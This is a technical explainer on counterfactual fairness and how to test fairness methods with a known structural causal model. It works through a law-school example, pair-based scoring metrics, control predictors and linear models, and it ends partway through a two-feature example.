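# Testing fairness methods for counterfactual fairness against a known structural causal model

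## What is counterfactual fairness, and why can real data not show whether it holds?

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or what marks a student will earn in law school. A prediction meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person's race, sex or other protected attribute been different. A protected attribute is one that should not affect the prediction. Choosing which attributes to protect is a moral or legal decision that the mathematics takes as given. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the standard and defined it using causal modelling.

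Real data cannot show whether counterfactual fairness holds because it records what happened to people, not what would have happened if a protected attribute, such as race or sex, had been different. To test a fairness method, researchers therefore simulate a population using equations they have chosen, compute both cases for each person, and compare the predictions.

### A causal model small enough to work by hand

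The equations belong to a structural causal model (SCM), which has one equation for each observable variable. Each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from background variables, which are unobserved inputs that nothing else in the model causes. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background variables.

Take students applying to a law school. Let A be 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, X the score on an entrance test, and Y the mark in the first-year exam. The background variable U measures how well prepared a student is, for reasons that have nothing to do with A. Suppose that

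$$A = U_A, \qquad X = 70 - 10A + 5U, \qquad Y = X + 5U,$$

where $U_A$ is a fair coin toss and U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the coin. Belonging to the group costs every member ten points on the test, and those ten points carry over into the exam mark.

The causal graph of this model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: A → X, X → Y, U → X and U → Y. X and Y, but not U, are descendants of A, meaning that A affects them directly or through other variables. The graph omits the form of the equations, so it does not show the ten points.

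In the model, test scores average 60 among students who happen to have A = 1. An intervention, written do(A = 1), instead sets A to 1 for every student. An analyst computes its result by replacing the equation for A with A = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. The average under this intervention is also 60, because A shares no cause with X.

Observing A = a and setting A to a give different averages for Y when A and Y share a common cause. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives a linear model in which a variable Z affects both A and Y, and A also affects Y. If every coefficient is 1 and every background variable is standard normal, people observed at A = a have an average Y of 1.5a, while setting A to a gives an average of a. The extra 0.5a comes from Z, which tends to be high where A is high.

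Observation and intervention both concern populations. Fairness to an individual concerns a counterfactual, such as what a student in group 1 who scored 65 would have scored in group 0. Averages can miss such differences completely. Loftus and colleagues show this with an example that can be restated as a lending rule. A bank approves group 0 applicants born on even dates and group 1 applicants born on odd dates. Half of all applicants get a loan whichever value an intervention gives to A, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

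### Abduction, action and prediction

An SCM answers the question about the student in three steps.

Abduction means inferring her background variables from her data. She has A = 1 and X = 65, so 65 = 70 − 10 + 5U. This gives U = 1, meaning she is one standard deviation better prepared than average.

Action replaces the equation for A with A = 0.

In the prediction step, we run the altered model with her own U. Her score becomes 70 + 5 = 75 and her exam mark becomes 75 + 5 = 80, compared with her actual mark of 70. In symbols, $X_{A \leftarrow 0}(U) = 75$ when U = 1, where $X_{A \leftarrow 0}(U)$ is the value X takes when A is set to 0 for a person with background U.

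Abduction does not always yield a single number. If the school recorded only that she passed, and the pass mark was 60, an analyst could conclude only that her U was at least 0. Her counterfactual score would then be a distribution over values from 70 upward.

### The definition

Write Ŷ for the prediction, to keep it apart from the outcome Y, and $\hat{Y}_a$ for the prediction a person would get with A set to a and the background variables unchanged. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and attribute a,

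$$P(\hat{Y}_a = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

whatever the prediction y and whatever other value a′ the attribute can take. In words: take everything known about a person, use it to infer that person's background variables, and the prediction must have the same distribution whichever value A is set to.

Both sides of the equation condition on A = a because both describe the same person. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2023) prints the definition incorrectly, with the flipped value of A in the condition on the right-hand side. Each side then describes people as they actually are. The equation therefore requires only that people in the two groups who have identical features receive identical predictions, which any predictor that ignores A would satisfy.

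A looser reading is also common. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes the criterion as a change in demographic information while other attributes remain constant. This is an attribute flip, which edits A in the record and leaves every other feature as it was. In the student model, however, changing A also changes the test score, because A is one of its causes. Two predictors show how much this matters. One returns X. The other returns 2X + 20A − 75, which equals 65 + 10U after substituting the equation for X.

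| Predictor | Actual record (A = 1, X = 65) | Counterfactual (A = 0, X = 75) | Attribute flip (A = 0, X = 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| 2X + 20A − 75 | 75 | 75 | 55 |

The attribute flip clears the unfair predictor and convicts the fair one.

The criterion also counts every causal path from A to the prediction, which people may dispute. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted about 44% of male graduate applicants and about 35% of female ones. Individual departments admitted men and women at similar rates, but women tended to apply to more selective departments. Someone who thinks applicants choose their department freely may want to exempt the path through that choice, and path-specific versions of the criterion allow this. Loftus and colleagues point out that socialisation also shapes the choice, so exempting it is a value judgement.

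### Same distribution or same prediction?

The definition compares two distributions, which is weaker than requiring each person's prediction to stay put. Suppose the bank's software tosses a hidden coin for every applicant, then approves heads in group 0 and tails in group 1. Given all that is on file, an applicant's chance of approval is one half under either value of A, and the rule meets the definition. With the coin lying as it fell, though, every applicant would have got the opposite answer. (The rule about birth dates fails the definition, provided the date is on file, because conditioning on the file then settles which answer the applicant gets.)

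Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the hidden-coin construction to separate equality in distribution from what mathematicians call almost sure equality. Kusner and colleagues had written down the stricter requirement themselves:

$$P(\hat{Y}_a = \hat{Y}_{a'} \mid A = a, X = x) = 1.$$

They preferred the weaker one, partly because they were unsure whether a predictor should count as unfair just because it adds fresh random noise in each case.

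For most predictors in use, the choice between the two versions makes no difference. Fawkes and Evans prove that they coincide when the prediction is a deterministic function of the recorded features. Once those features are known, the actual prediction is a single number, so a counterfactual prediction with the same distribution must equal that number. Kusner and colleagues require only that the prediction be a deterministic function of U and X, which is too weak a condition. If X merely copies A, and U is the hidden coin, the bank's rule meets this condition but still reverses every decision in the counterfactual.

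### Predictors that pass automatically

Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. If no causal path leads from A to a variable W, replacing the equation for A does not change any of the equations that determine W, so W keeps its value when the background variables keep theirs. A function that uses only such variables therefore gives the same output whatever value A is set to.

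Background variables count as non-descendants, since nothing in the model causes them. That is why 65 + 10U passes.

The lemma often leaves few features to use. Kusner and colleagues illustrate their approach with a survey of 21,790 American law students. They judged that race and sex had affected the admission test score, the earlier grade average and the first-year grade, so no recorded feature was safe to use. A predictor for those students had to use unmeasured background variables, which only a causal model could supply.

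The converse of the lemma fails, because a predictor that uses descendants of A can still be counterfactually fair if the effects of A cancel. In the formula 2X + 20A − 75, group membership lowers X by ten points and therefore 2X by 20, which the term 20A adds back. Effects can also cancel with a single input. In an example from Fawkes and Evans, a coin toss sets a feature to 0 or 1 in one group and to 2 or 3 in the other. The attribute changes the feature for everyone, but whether the feature is odd or even depends only on the coin. A predictor that uses only whether the feature is odd or even is therefore counterfactually fair, even though its one input is a descendant of A.

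Such cases are rare. Fawkes and Evans show that when all variables are discrete, the fair functions of recorded features are exactly the functions of non-descendants of A, except in a set of models with measure zero. (In the same sense, a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of hitting one particular value.) So if A affects every feature, only constant predictions are fair. A correction has to work for everyone, but in a typical discrete model A changes a feature for some people and not for others whose records look identical, so no formula applied to the record can undo the effect for all of them. One formula is enough in the student model because that model is continuous and subtracts exactly ten points from every member of the group.

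### Unawareness and demographic parity

The predictor that returns X is unaware, meaning that it is not given A but may use features that A affects. Unawareness is the oldest and simplest approach to fairness, but counterfactual fairness rules it out wherever A affects the inputs. In the student model, the fair predictor must be given A because it cannot recover U from the score otherwise.

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group. Checking it takes only the predictions and the group labels, not a causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two criteria are nearly the same. Half of the argument, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, holds if the background variables are independent of A. Averaging the definition over everyone in a group then shows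 that a counterfactually fair predictor has the same distribution in each group. The condition would fail if, for example, the region where students grew up influenced both their group and their preparation. In that case, 65 + 10U would still be counterfactually fair, but one group would receive higher predictions on average.

For the other half, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity, label its output the background variable, and observe that a function of the background variable is fair. Silva (2024), a co-inventor of counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that labelling a computed quantity U does not make it a cause. In Silva's counterexample, each person has two potential scores, one under A = 0 and one under A = 1, both normally distributed, with correlation ρ between them. The predictor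 is a person's standing within their own group, measured in standard deviations from the group mean, so it satisfies parity by construction. But if someone stands one standard deviation above the mean in one group, her standing in the other group would have mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². She is certain to have the same standing in both groups only when ρ = 1. In the student model, ρ = 1 because the same U enters both scores.

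The argument about parity therefore turns on ρ, a correlation between two scores that no real person ever has together.

### Why the data cannot supply the other case

The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which Holland (1986) named in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, is that nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment or, therefore, the treatment's effect on that unit. In counterfactual fairness, the unit is a person and the protected attribute takes the place of the treatment. A real dataset of test scores therefore records each person's score only under their actual value of that attribute.

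| Student | A | Score under A = 0 | Score under A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ? | 65 |
| 2 | 0 | 65 | ? |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | ? |
| 4 | 1 | ? | 50 |

Each additional student is observed under only one value of A, so their counterfactual values are missing too. The same is true of any additional feature that A affects.

Access to the predictor does not help either, because an auditor can run it on any record she has but does not have the counterfactual record she would need. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher can score predictions against recorded outcomes held back from training, but real data contain no recorded counterfactuals to use this way.

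Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rely on assumptions that usually cannot be tested. The first is to estimate the average outcome under each treatment, using different units for each. This works well for drug trials, but an average can hide effects on individuals, as in the example of the bank that sorted applicants by birth date. The second is to assume that a unit stays the same over time, so that it can be observed under one treatment and then the other, as people do when they flick a light switch to see what it controls. This does not work for group membership, because a person cannot grow up once in each group.

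Some experiments come close to showing both cases. Researchers can randomise the names on job applications and compare how employers respond. Kusner and colleagues interpret these experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it. The rest of the application stays the same, so the experiment does not measure any earlier effect of race on schooling or work history.

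A common substitute is to compare similar individuals from different groups. The idea goes back to individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. Loftus and colleagues note that this comparison resembles statistical matching, where an observed person from the other group stands in for the missing counterfactual. The result depends on which variables are used to match people. Students 1 and 2 in the table have the same score, but under the equations above, student 1 has U = 1 and student 2 has U = −1, so matching on score pairs a well-prepared student with a poorly prepared one. The unaware predictor gives both 65 and passes the comparison. Matching only on variables that A does not affect, such as age, avoids that mistake, but two students of the same age can still differ in preparation (U), which the definition holds fixed.

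More careful versions of the idea reintroduce a causal model. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) compares two groups of similar people instead of one person with one counterfactual, which makes it possible to say whether a difference is statistically significant. It detects individual discrimination even in some cases where the model being tested is counterfactually fair, so it measures something related to counterfactual fairness but different from it. A later paper with the same main title, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), lists an SCM and a causal graph among the method's required inputs.

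Studies that report counterfactual fairness on real data also get their counterfactuals from a model. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses both synthetic and real data. The equations for its synthetic datasets are known, so it computes counterfactuals by changing A in the equation for X while keeping the noise fixed. The equations behind its law school data are unknown, so it fits a linear causal model to the records and uses that model to compute each student's counterfactual. The model assumes that no other variable in the data affects race or gender, and that the first-year average affects no other variable. These counterfactuals are only as accurate as the fitted equations. As Duong and colleagues observe, the true causal model is usually unknown and hard to validate in real settings, and different equations can fit the same records equally well.

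## How is a known causal model turned into a test?

With a known causal model, a researcher can generate each simulated person's data under both values of the protected attribute A, keeping the background variables the same. These two versions form a counterfactual pair. A fairness method learns from one version, as it would from a real record, and the researcher holds back the other to check the method's predictions.

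### The procedure

The reference model is the full set of equations and distributions that generates the people and their counterfactuals. When A is binary (0 or 1), the test runs as follows.

1. Fix the reference model: write an equation for every variable and a distribution for every background variable.
2. Draw the background variables for each simulated person, including whatever decides which group the person is actually in.
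3. Run the equations twice for each person, with A set to 0 and then to 1, keeping the other background variables the same. The run that matches the person's actual group is the factual record, and the other is the counterfactual record.
4. Set some people aside for testing. Train the fairness method on the factual records of the rest.
5. Apply the trained predictor to both records of every test person.
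6. Subtract one prediction from the other to get each person's counterfactual gap, and summarise the gaps.

The researcher sampled the background variables, so the procedure does not need abduction to infer them. In the law school model, a student with U = 1 has the records (A = 0, X = 75) and (A = 1, X = 65), whichever is factual.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on random models in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*. They generated causal graphs with 10, 20, 30 or 40 variables and twice as many arrows as variables, 100 graphs of each size, and picked two variables at random as the protected attribute and the outcome. Each variable was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normal noise. They simulated 1,000 people from each model, used 800 for training, and kept each person's noise the same in the counterfactual record.

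Such counterfactuals are exact only if the model is the process that generated the data, as *CasualSynth* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic records, points out. A simulation meets this condition because the model generates its data. To obtain known counterfactuals, a researcher can write the equations by hand or fit a generative model to real data, according to *ProCause* (2025), which evaluates methods for recommending actions in business processes.

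A fitted model gives exact counterfactuals only for the people it generates. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fits a generative model to the records of American law students and simulates every student in the test from it, so each student's background variables are known. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) also fits models to real records but keeps the real people as the factual cases, so its counterfactuals are only estimates.

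### What the method may see

Zhou and colleagues hid the counterfactuals from the methods they tested and used them only for scoring. A method that can see them can pass by arithmetic. Take any predictor f, however unfair, and average its outputs over the pair:

$$\hat{Y} = P(A=0)\,f(x_0, 0) + P(A=1)\,f(x_1, 1),$$

where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the person's features under the two values of A. The average is the same whichever record is factual, so the gap is zero. Zhou and colleagues propose this average as a fairness method and prove that, given the true counterfactuals, it is perfectly fair for any f. A score of zero then confirms the algebra. It does not show that the method could have found $x_0$ for a person of whom it had seen only $x_1$.

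Finding the missing counterfactual record is the hard part. The most accurate predictor in the student model is f(X, A) = 2X + 10A − 70, which reproduces the exam mark exactly. Suppose a method averages this predictor over each student's actual and counterfactual records, but estimates that being in group A = 1 lowers the entrance test score by 8 points, when the true effect is 10. For the student with A = 1 and X = 65, it calculates a counterfactual score of 73 instead of 75 and predicts (70 + 76)/2 = 73. For her true counterfactual record, with A = 0 and X = 75, it calculates a score of 67 in the other group and predicts (80 + 74)/2 = 77, so her two predictions differ by 4 marks.

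Zhou and colleagues prove that the mean gap of such a method is at most Lε, where ε is the largest error in an estimated counterfactual and L is the most that f can change when x changes by one unit. Here both are 2, so the bound is 4, which equals the student's gap.

The difficulty of the test therefore depends on what information the researcher provides. A method given the equations can calculate the missing record if it can recover U from them. A method given only the causal graph has to estimate the ten points, and one given only data also has to work out which variables A affects. Two scores are comparable only if the methods started with the same information. Zuo and colleagues gave their methods a partial graph derived from the true one, arguing that existing algorithms recover it accurately from large samples. In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, three established methods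 scored exactly zero when given the true counterfactuals, but none scored exactly zero after the researchers added random noise to the background variables.

### Scores for pairs

Write $\hat{y}_i$ for person i's factual prediction and $\hat{y}_i^{\,cf}$ for the counterfactual one. The most common score is the mean absolute gap over n test people:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_i^{\,cf}\right|.$$

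Several of these papers call the mean absolute gap the "total effect", a term that elsewhere means the signed change. For the bank that sorted applicants by birth date, as many decisions would switch one way as the other, so the average signed change is zero, but the mean absolute gap is 1, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

Zhou and colleagues also compute the score separately for people whose factual records are in group 0 and in group 1. If the background variables are independent of A in the reference model, these two averages can differ only by chance, because a given U produces the same two records whichever one is factual. When the counterfactuals are estimated, the averages can differ by more than chance. In one of the tests on census records by Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, an uncorrected classifier scored 0.19 for one sex and 0.25 for the other. Either their model's inferred background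 variables had different distributions for men and women, or the model did not reproduce the records exactly.

For yes-or-no decisions, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, count how many decisions change. The positive switch rate (PSR) is the share of refused people who would have been accepted in the other group. The negative switch rate (NSR) is the share of accepted people who would have been refused:

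$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i = 0,\ \hat{y}_i^{\,cf} = 1\}}{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i = 0\}}, \qquad \text{NSR} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i = 1,\ \hat{y}_i^{\,cf} = 0\}}{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i = 1\}}.$$

Suppose the law school admits everyone who scores at least 65. A student needs U of at least 1 to get in if she is in group 1, but only −1 if she is in group 0. Switching groups would get 81% of the refused students in group 1 admitted and 81% of the admitted students in group 0 refused. It would change no other decisions. If the researcher pools the groups, both rates are 68% and no longer show which group the rule harms. Valério and colleagues report the rates separately for changes from A = 0 to A = 1 and from A = 1 to A = 0.

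Switch rates depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 65, a score that moves from 64.9 to 65.1 counts as a switch, but one that moves from 65 to 95 does not, so the size of the score change should be reported with the rate. Papers also use different names for the switch rate. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports a "counterfactual disparity" and notes that it is the same metric as another paper's switch rate.

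Some predictors return a range of values instead of one number. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* compares the two ranges in a pair, C and C′, by the share of their combined length that they do not have in common:

$$1 - \frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}.$$

The ranges 60–80 and 70–90 overlap on 10 of the 30 marks they span, so they score 0.67. In the paper's synthetic regression test, uncorrected ranges averaged 0.71. The three established methods scored between 0.115 and 0.135 with noisy counterfactuals. The paper's own method scored zero when given the true counterfactuals, but its underlying predictor still had a mean absolute gap of 1.22. A researcher therefore has to score the output that the decision will use.

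### When the groups match and the people do not

A predictor that returns 65 + 10U for students in group 0 and 65 − 10U for students in group 1 rewards preparation in the first group and penalises it in the second.

| Student | U | Prediction with A = 0 | Prediction with A = 1 | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
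| 4 | 1.5 | 80 | 50 | 30 |

Both prediction columns contain 50, 60, 70 and 80. In the whole population U is symmetric about zero, so the predictions have the same distribution in both groups and satisfy demographic parity. The mean absolute gap is still about 16 marks. These papers often plot the distribution of factual predictions over that of counterfactual ones. The two curves would coincide for this predictor, as they do for a fair one.

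In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) built a simulation with the same reversal. A background variable V, standing for ability, raises the feature X in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that equalises the groups' overall distributions reduced the distance between them to 0.00 but left a quarter of the original predictor's counterfactual unfairness.

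They measure distance with the Wasserstein-2 metric. For two distributions P and Q of a single number, its square is the average squared difference between their quantiles:

$$W_2^2(P, Q) = \int_0^1 \left(F_P^{-1}(t) - F_Q^{-1}(t)\right)^2 dt,$$

where $F_P^{-1}(t)$ is the value below which a fraction t of P lies. For two samples of equal size, this means sorting both and comparing them rank by rank. On the full columns of the table it gives zero. Within each row, where U is fixed, it gives the squared gap. Generali Lince and colleagues therefore compare the groups only among people with the same V, measure how far each group's predictions lie from a compromise distribution between the groups, and average the squared distances over V.

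Their counterfactuals also hold less fixed than those in step 3, because they keep V the same but redraw the remaining noise in X. In their example, a distracting neighbour spoils a student's homework but may be absent in the counterfactual. A predictor can pass this version of the test even if it would treat the student differently in the other group with the same neighbour present.

### Is absolute error the wrong score?

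The definition of counterfactual fairness compares distributions. Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, argue that most earlier work tests it too weakly, by measuring the squared or absolute error between the distributions' means. This error can be zero even when the distributions differ. They give the example of two normal distributions, N(0, 1) and N(0, 2), which have the same mean but different spreads.

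They propose a score based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares distributions through a measure of similarity between values, called a kernel:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(p, p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q, q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p, q)], \qquad k(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + (p - q)^2}}.$$

Here p and p′ are independent draws from P, q and q′ are independent draws from Q, and ρ is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. With this kernel, the result is zero only if P and Q are identical. To score a predictor, Kher and colleagues draw many values of the background variables that fit a person's record, compute the predictions under the actual and the altered A, and take the squared MMD between the two sets of predictions. They then average over people. (The paper prints the definition as an attribute flip, but the score regenerates the other features.)

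The criticism applies to differences between means, but not to the mean absolute gap over pairs that share their noise. That gap is zero only if practically everyone's two predictions are equal, in which case the distributions are equal too. The score can err only by being too strict, as it is for the bank with the hidden coin, which satisfies the definition but has a mean absolute gap of 1.

When a record fully determines the background variables and the predictor adds no randomness of its own, the two approaches agree about which predictors pass. Each distribution in the MMD formula is then a single number, and for a gap of d the formula reduces to

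$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\rho}} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{\rho + d^2}}.$$

The kernel score rises with the gap but soon levels off, so it is a poor guide to how many marks a student loses. With ρ = 1, a gap of 10 marks scores 1.80, a gap of 15 marks scores 1.87, and no gap can score more than 2. The score suits cases where the record leaves U uncertain, such as when the school stores only whether a student passed.

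### Controls

Before trusting a score, the researcher should run the test on predictors whose results she can work out in advance. The table lists four such predictors for the student model, each a linear formula whose coefficients minimise squared error. The last column gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) against the students' factual exam marks.

| Predictor | Inputs | Mean absolute gap | RMSE |
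|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + 10A − 70 | X and A | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5X − 32.5 | X only | 15 | 3.5 |
| 65 + 10U | true background variable | 0 | 5 |
| 65 | none | 0 | 11.2 |

The predictor built on the true U must score zero; if it doesn't, the program is faulty. One likely fault is drawing a new U for the counterfactual record, which would give this fair predictor a mean gap of about 11. The same predictor written as 2X + 20A − 75 is also worth running, and it must score zero too. It catches a program that changes A without updating X, which the version using U directly would miss.

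The two predictors that use A or its descendants freely should each have a known gap above zero. The unaware predictor has the larger gap. It cannot distinguish a score lowered by group membership from one lowered by poor preparation, so it deducts 15 marks for a ten-mark disadvantage.

In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a predictor limited to true non-descendants of A scored 0.000 at every graph size. On ten-variable graphs, a predictor given every feature averaged 0.288 and an unaware predictor averaged 0.200. On 40-variable graphs, these averages fell to 0.095 and 0.075. A fairness method that scored 0.07 on the larger graphs would have barely improved on the unaware predictor, but a reader could not tell that from its score alone.

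A constant prediction always passes, as both Zhou and colleagues and Kher and colleagues note, so a gap without an error figure beside it is uninformative. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because the factual marks themselves contain the effect of A. Zhou and colleagues calculate the minimum for cases where U is independent of A and the record determines U. Compared with the best unconstrained predictor, perfect fairness raises the mean squared error by at least

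$$\text{Var}(A)\;\mathbb{E}_U\!\left[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=0]\big)^2\right].$$

In the student model, the coin toss has variance 1/4 and the difference is ten marks for everyone, which gives 1/4 × 10² = 25. The square root is 5, so no fair predictor can be more accurate than 65 + 10U.

Many methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so a single pair of accuracy and fairness scores may reflect the setting more than the method. Kher and colleagues vary the setting, plot fairness against accuracy, and compare the areas under the curves. Zhou and colleagues produce a curve by blending each method's predictions with those of an unconstrained predictor. The shape of such curves depends on the units of the fairness score. An equal blend of the first and third predictors in the table halves every gap, from 10 marks to 5, but reduces a squared score,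 such as the squared Wasserstein distance, by three-quarters.

### Sampling error and tolerance

Pairs remove much of the noise from the comparison. In the student model, entrance scores differ by exactly ten points within every pair, whereas comparing the average scores of 100 students from each group would estimate that difference with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which uses pairs of résumés, recommends standard statistical tests for paired data, namely the signed-rank test for scores and McNemar's test for yes-or-no decisions. It also notes that common fairness toolkits lose the statistical power that pairing provides. However, both tests are designed to detect a shift in one direction. McNemar's test compares the number of decisions that switch from no to yes with the number that switch from yes to no, so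 the bank that sorts applicants by birth date would pass it even though every decision switches. These tests can show that a rule disadvantages one group, but passing them does not establish counterfactual fairness.

A researcher can simulate enough test pairs to make the error from the test sample negligible. The size of the training sample matters more. Suppose a method knows the form of the equations and estimates the ten points from the difference between the groups' average scores. With 1,000 training students, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.25. The fair predictor multiplies X by 2, so every student's gap will be about half a mark. With 100,000 training students, the gap will be about 0.05 marks. Repeating the test with larger training samples distinguishes this kind of error, which shrinks, from unfairness that remains however much data the method has.

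Requiring exactly zero measured unfairness would fail a sound method that has to learn from finite data, so the researcher needs a tolerance, chosen before she sees the results and expressed in units that matter to the decision, such as marks. Distances between distributions also need a tolerance because two finite samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the estimated distance is usually above zero even for a fair predictor. Generali Lince and colleagues group people into intervals of V, because their score requires people with the same V and no two people share a continuous value exactly. Wide intervals mix people who differ, and narrow ones contain too few people to compare. With the best width, their bound on the remaining unfairness of their method shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight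 times as many people.

### Averages and individuals

A mean gap of half a mark could arise because every student's prediction moves by half a mark, or because one student in a hundred loses 50 marks and nobody else is affected. Counterfactual fairness must hold for every combination of features and attribute, so the second predictor still fails even though its predictions for the other 99 students don't change.

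This problem does not arise in the student model, because each linear predictor in the table of controls has the same gap for everyone. When relationships are curved, the gap can differ from person to person. Zhou and colleagues include test models in which the outcome depends on the cube of X. In a simple case where X = U − A and the predictor returns X³, the gap is 3U² − 3U + 1, which averages 4 over the population. It is 0.25 for a person with U = 0.5 and more than 19 for about one person in forty.

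The mean absolute gap is still adequate for detecting whether any appreciable share of people have a gap, since absolute values cannot cancel. To describe how unfair an imperfect predictor is, the researcher also needs the share of people whose gap exceeds the tolerance τ,

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : |\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_i^{\,cf}| > \tau\},$$

together with a high percentile and the largest gap in the sample. The largest gap depends on how many people she simulates, because rare values of U turn up only in large samples.

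An average over many reference models can hide large differences between them, just as an average over people can. Zuo and colleagues report a mean gap of 0.288 for their unrestricted predictor, with a standard deviation of 0.363. They trace the spread to about 10 of the 100 random graphs, in which almost every variable is a descendant of A. The standard deviation describes how much the gap varies between causal models. The standard error of the mean is a tenth of that, about 0.036, because there are 100 graphs. One of their own methods, which allows features that might be descendants of A, had a mean gap of only 0.023 but a standard deviation of 0.123, a pattern that arises when the gap is close to zero in most models and large in a few.

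## When does a linear causal model make counterfactual fairness testable?

In the student model, being in group 1 lowers everyone's test score by the same ten points, so each linear predictor had a single gap for all students. The same holds in every causal model with linear equations and additive noise. A researcher can then calculate the gap from the coefficients without simulation. If the protected attribute A is also uncorrelated with the background variables, she can estimate the gap from ordinary records, in which each person appears only once.

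### One shift for everyone

Suppose each feature is a weighted sum of other features, the protected attribute and a background variable of its own. With the features collected in a vector X, the model is

$$X = BX + dA + U.$$

The entry of the matrix B in row i and column j is the direct effect of feature j on feature i. The vector d holds the direct effects of A. Constants, such as the 70 in the student model, can go into U. Moving BX to the left-hand side and multiplying by the inverse of I − B gives

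$$X = tA + R, \qquad t = (I-B)^{-1}d, \qquad R = (I-B)^{-1}U.$$

The inverse exists whenever the causal graph has no cycles, and for k features it equals I + B + B² + … + B^(k−1). In t, the term d is the effect of A along single arrows, Bd is the effect through one intermediate feature, B²d the effect through two, and so on. Each entry of t is therefore the total effect of A on a feature, which *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models* (Cai and Kuroki, 2012) defines as the product of the coefficients along each directed path from A to the feature, summed over all such paths. This rule comes from the path analysis that Sewall Wright developed from 1921 onwards.

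Setting A to a′ changes neither U nor R. A person with features x and attribute a therefore has the counterfactual features

$$x' = x + t(a' - a).$$

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) derive this shift in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* and point out that it does not depend on the distribution of the background variables. Abduction requires only a subtraction, because x − ta recovers the person's R exactly. With one cause and one effect, the formula reduces to the observed effect plus the coefficient times the change in the cause, as in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024).

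Now take a linear predictor, Ŷ = w·X + cA, with or without a constant. Its counterfactual gap is

$$\hat{Y}_{a'} - \hat{Y}_a = (w \cdot t + c)(a' - a).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the individual, so everyone has the same gap, and the predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when w·t + c = 0. In the student model t is −10, and the fair predictor 2X + 20A − 75 gives 2 × (−10) + 20 = 0. Because everyone has the same gap, gains and losses cannot cancel. Zhou and colleagues' rule that a predictor is fair if and only if its total effect is zero therefore holds here whether the total effect is a signed or an absolute average.

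Once t is known, fair predictors are easy to build. The researcher picks any feature weights w and sets c = −w·t. The prediction is then w·(X − tA) = w·R, and A does not affect R. Kusner and colleagues built one of their law school predictors this way. They regressed earlier grades and entrance test scores on race and sex, then predicted first-year grades from the residuals, the parts of those grades and scores that the regression did not explain.

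Zuo and colleagues agree that the effects of A can cancel in this way but do not rely on it, because the cancellation depends on the structural equations, which even experiments on every variable could not verify. Their fair methods therefore select features instead of correcting them, which reduces accuracy. On their ten-variable graphs, a predictor limited to true non-descendants of A had an average error (RMSE) of 1.07, against 0.62 for a predictor given everything. The corrected features X − tA include every non-descendant unchanged, since its entry in t is zero, and add any information about R from the descendants of A. With the true t and enough data, a linear predictor built on the corrected features would do at least as well as one limited to non-descendants, and would still have a gap of zero.

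A single vector t also assumes that every one-unit increase in A has the same effect. If A takes the values 0, 1 and 2, as in some of Zuo and colleagues' simulations, moving from 0 to 1 must have the same effect as moving from 1 to 2. For unordered groups, it is safer to give each group its own yes-or-no variable and its own total effects. The condition must then hold for each group separately.

### A two-feature example

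Consider the equations

$$X_1 = 2A + U_1, \qquad X_2 = A + 0.5X_1 + U_2.$$

A affects X₂ directly, by 1, and through X₁, by 2 × 0.5 = 1. In matrix form,

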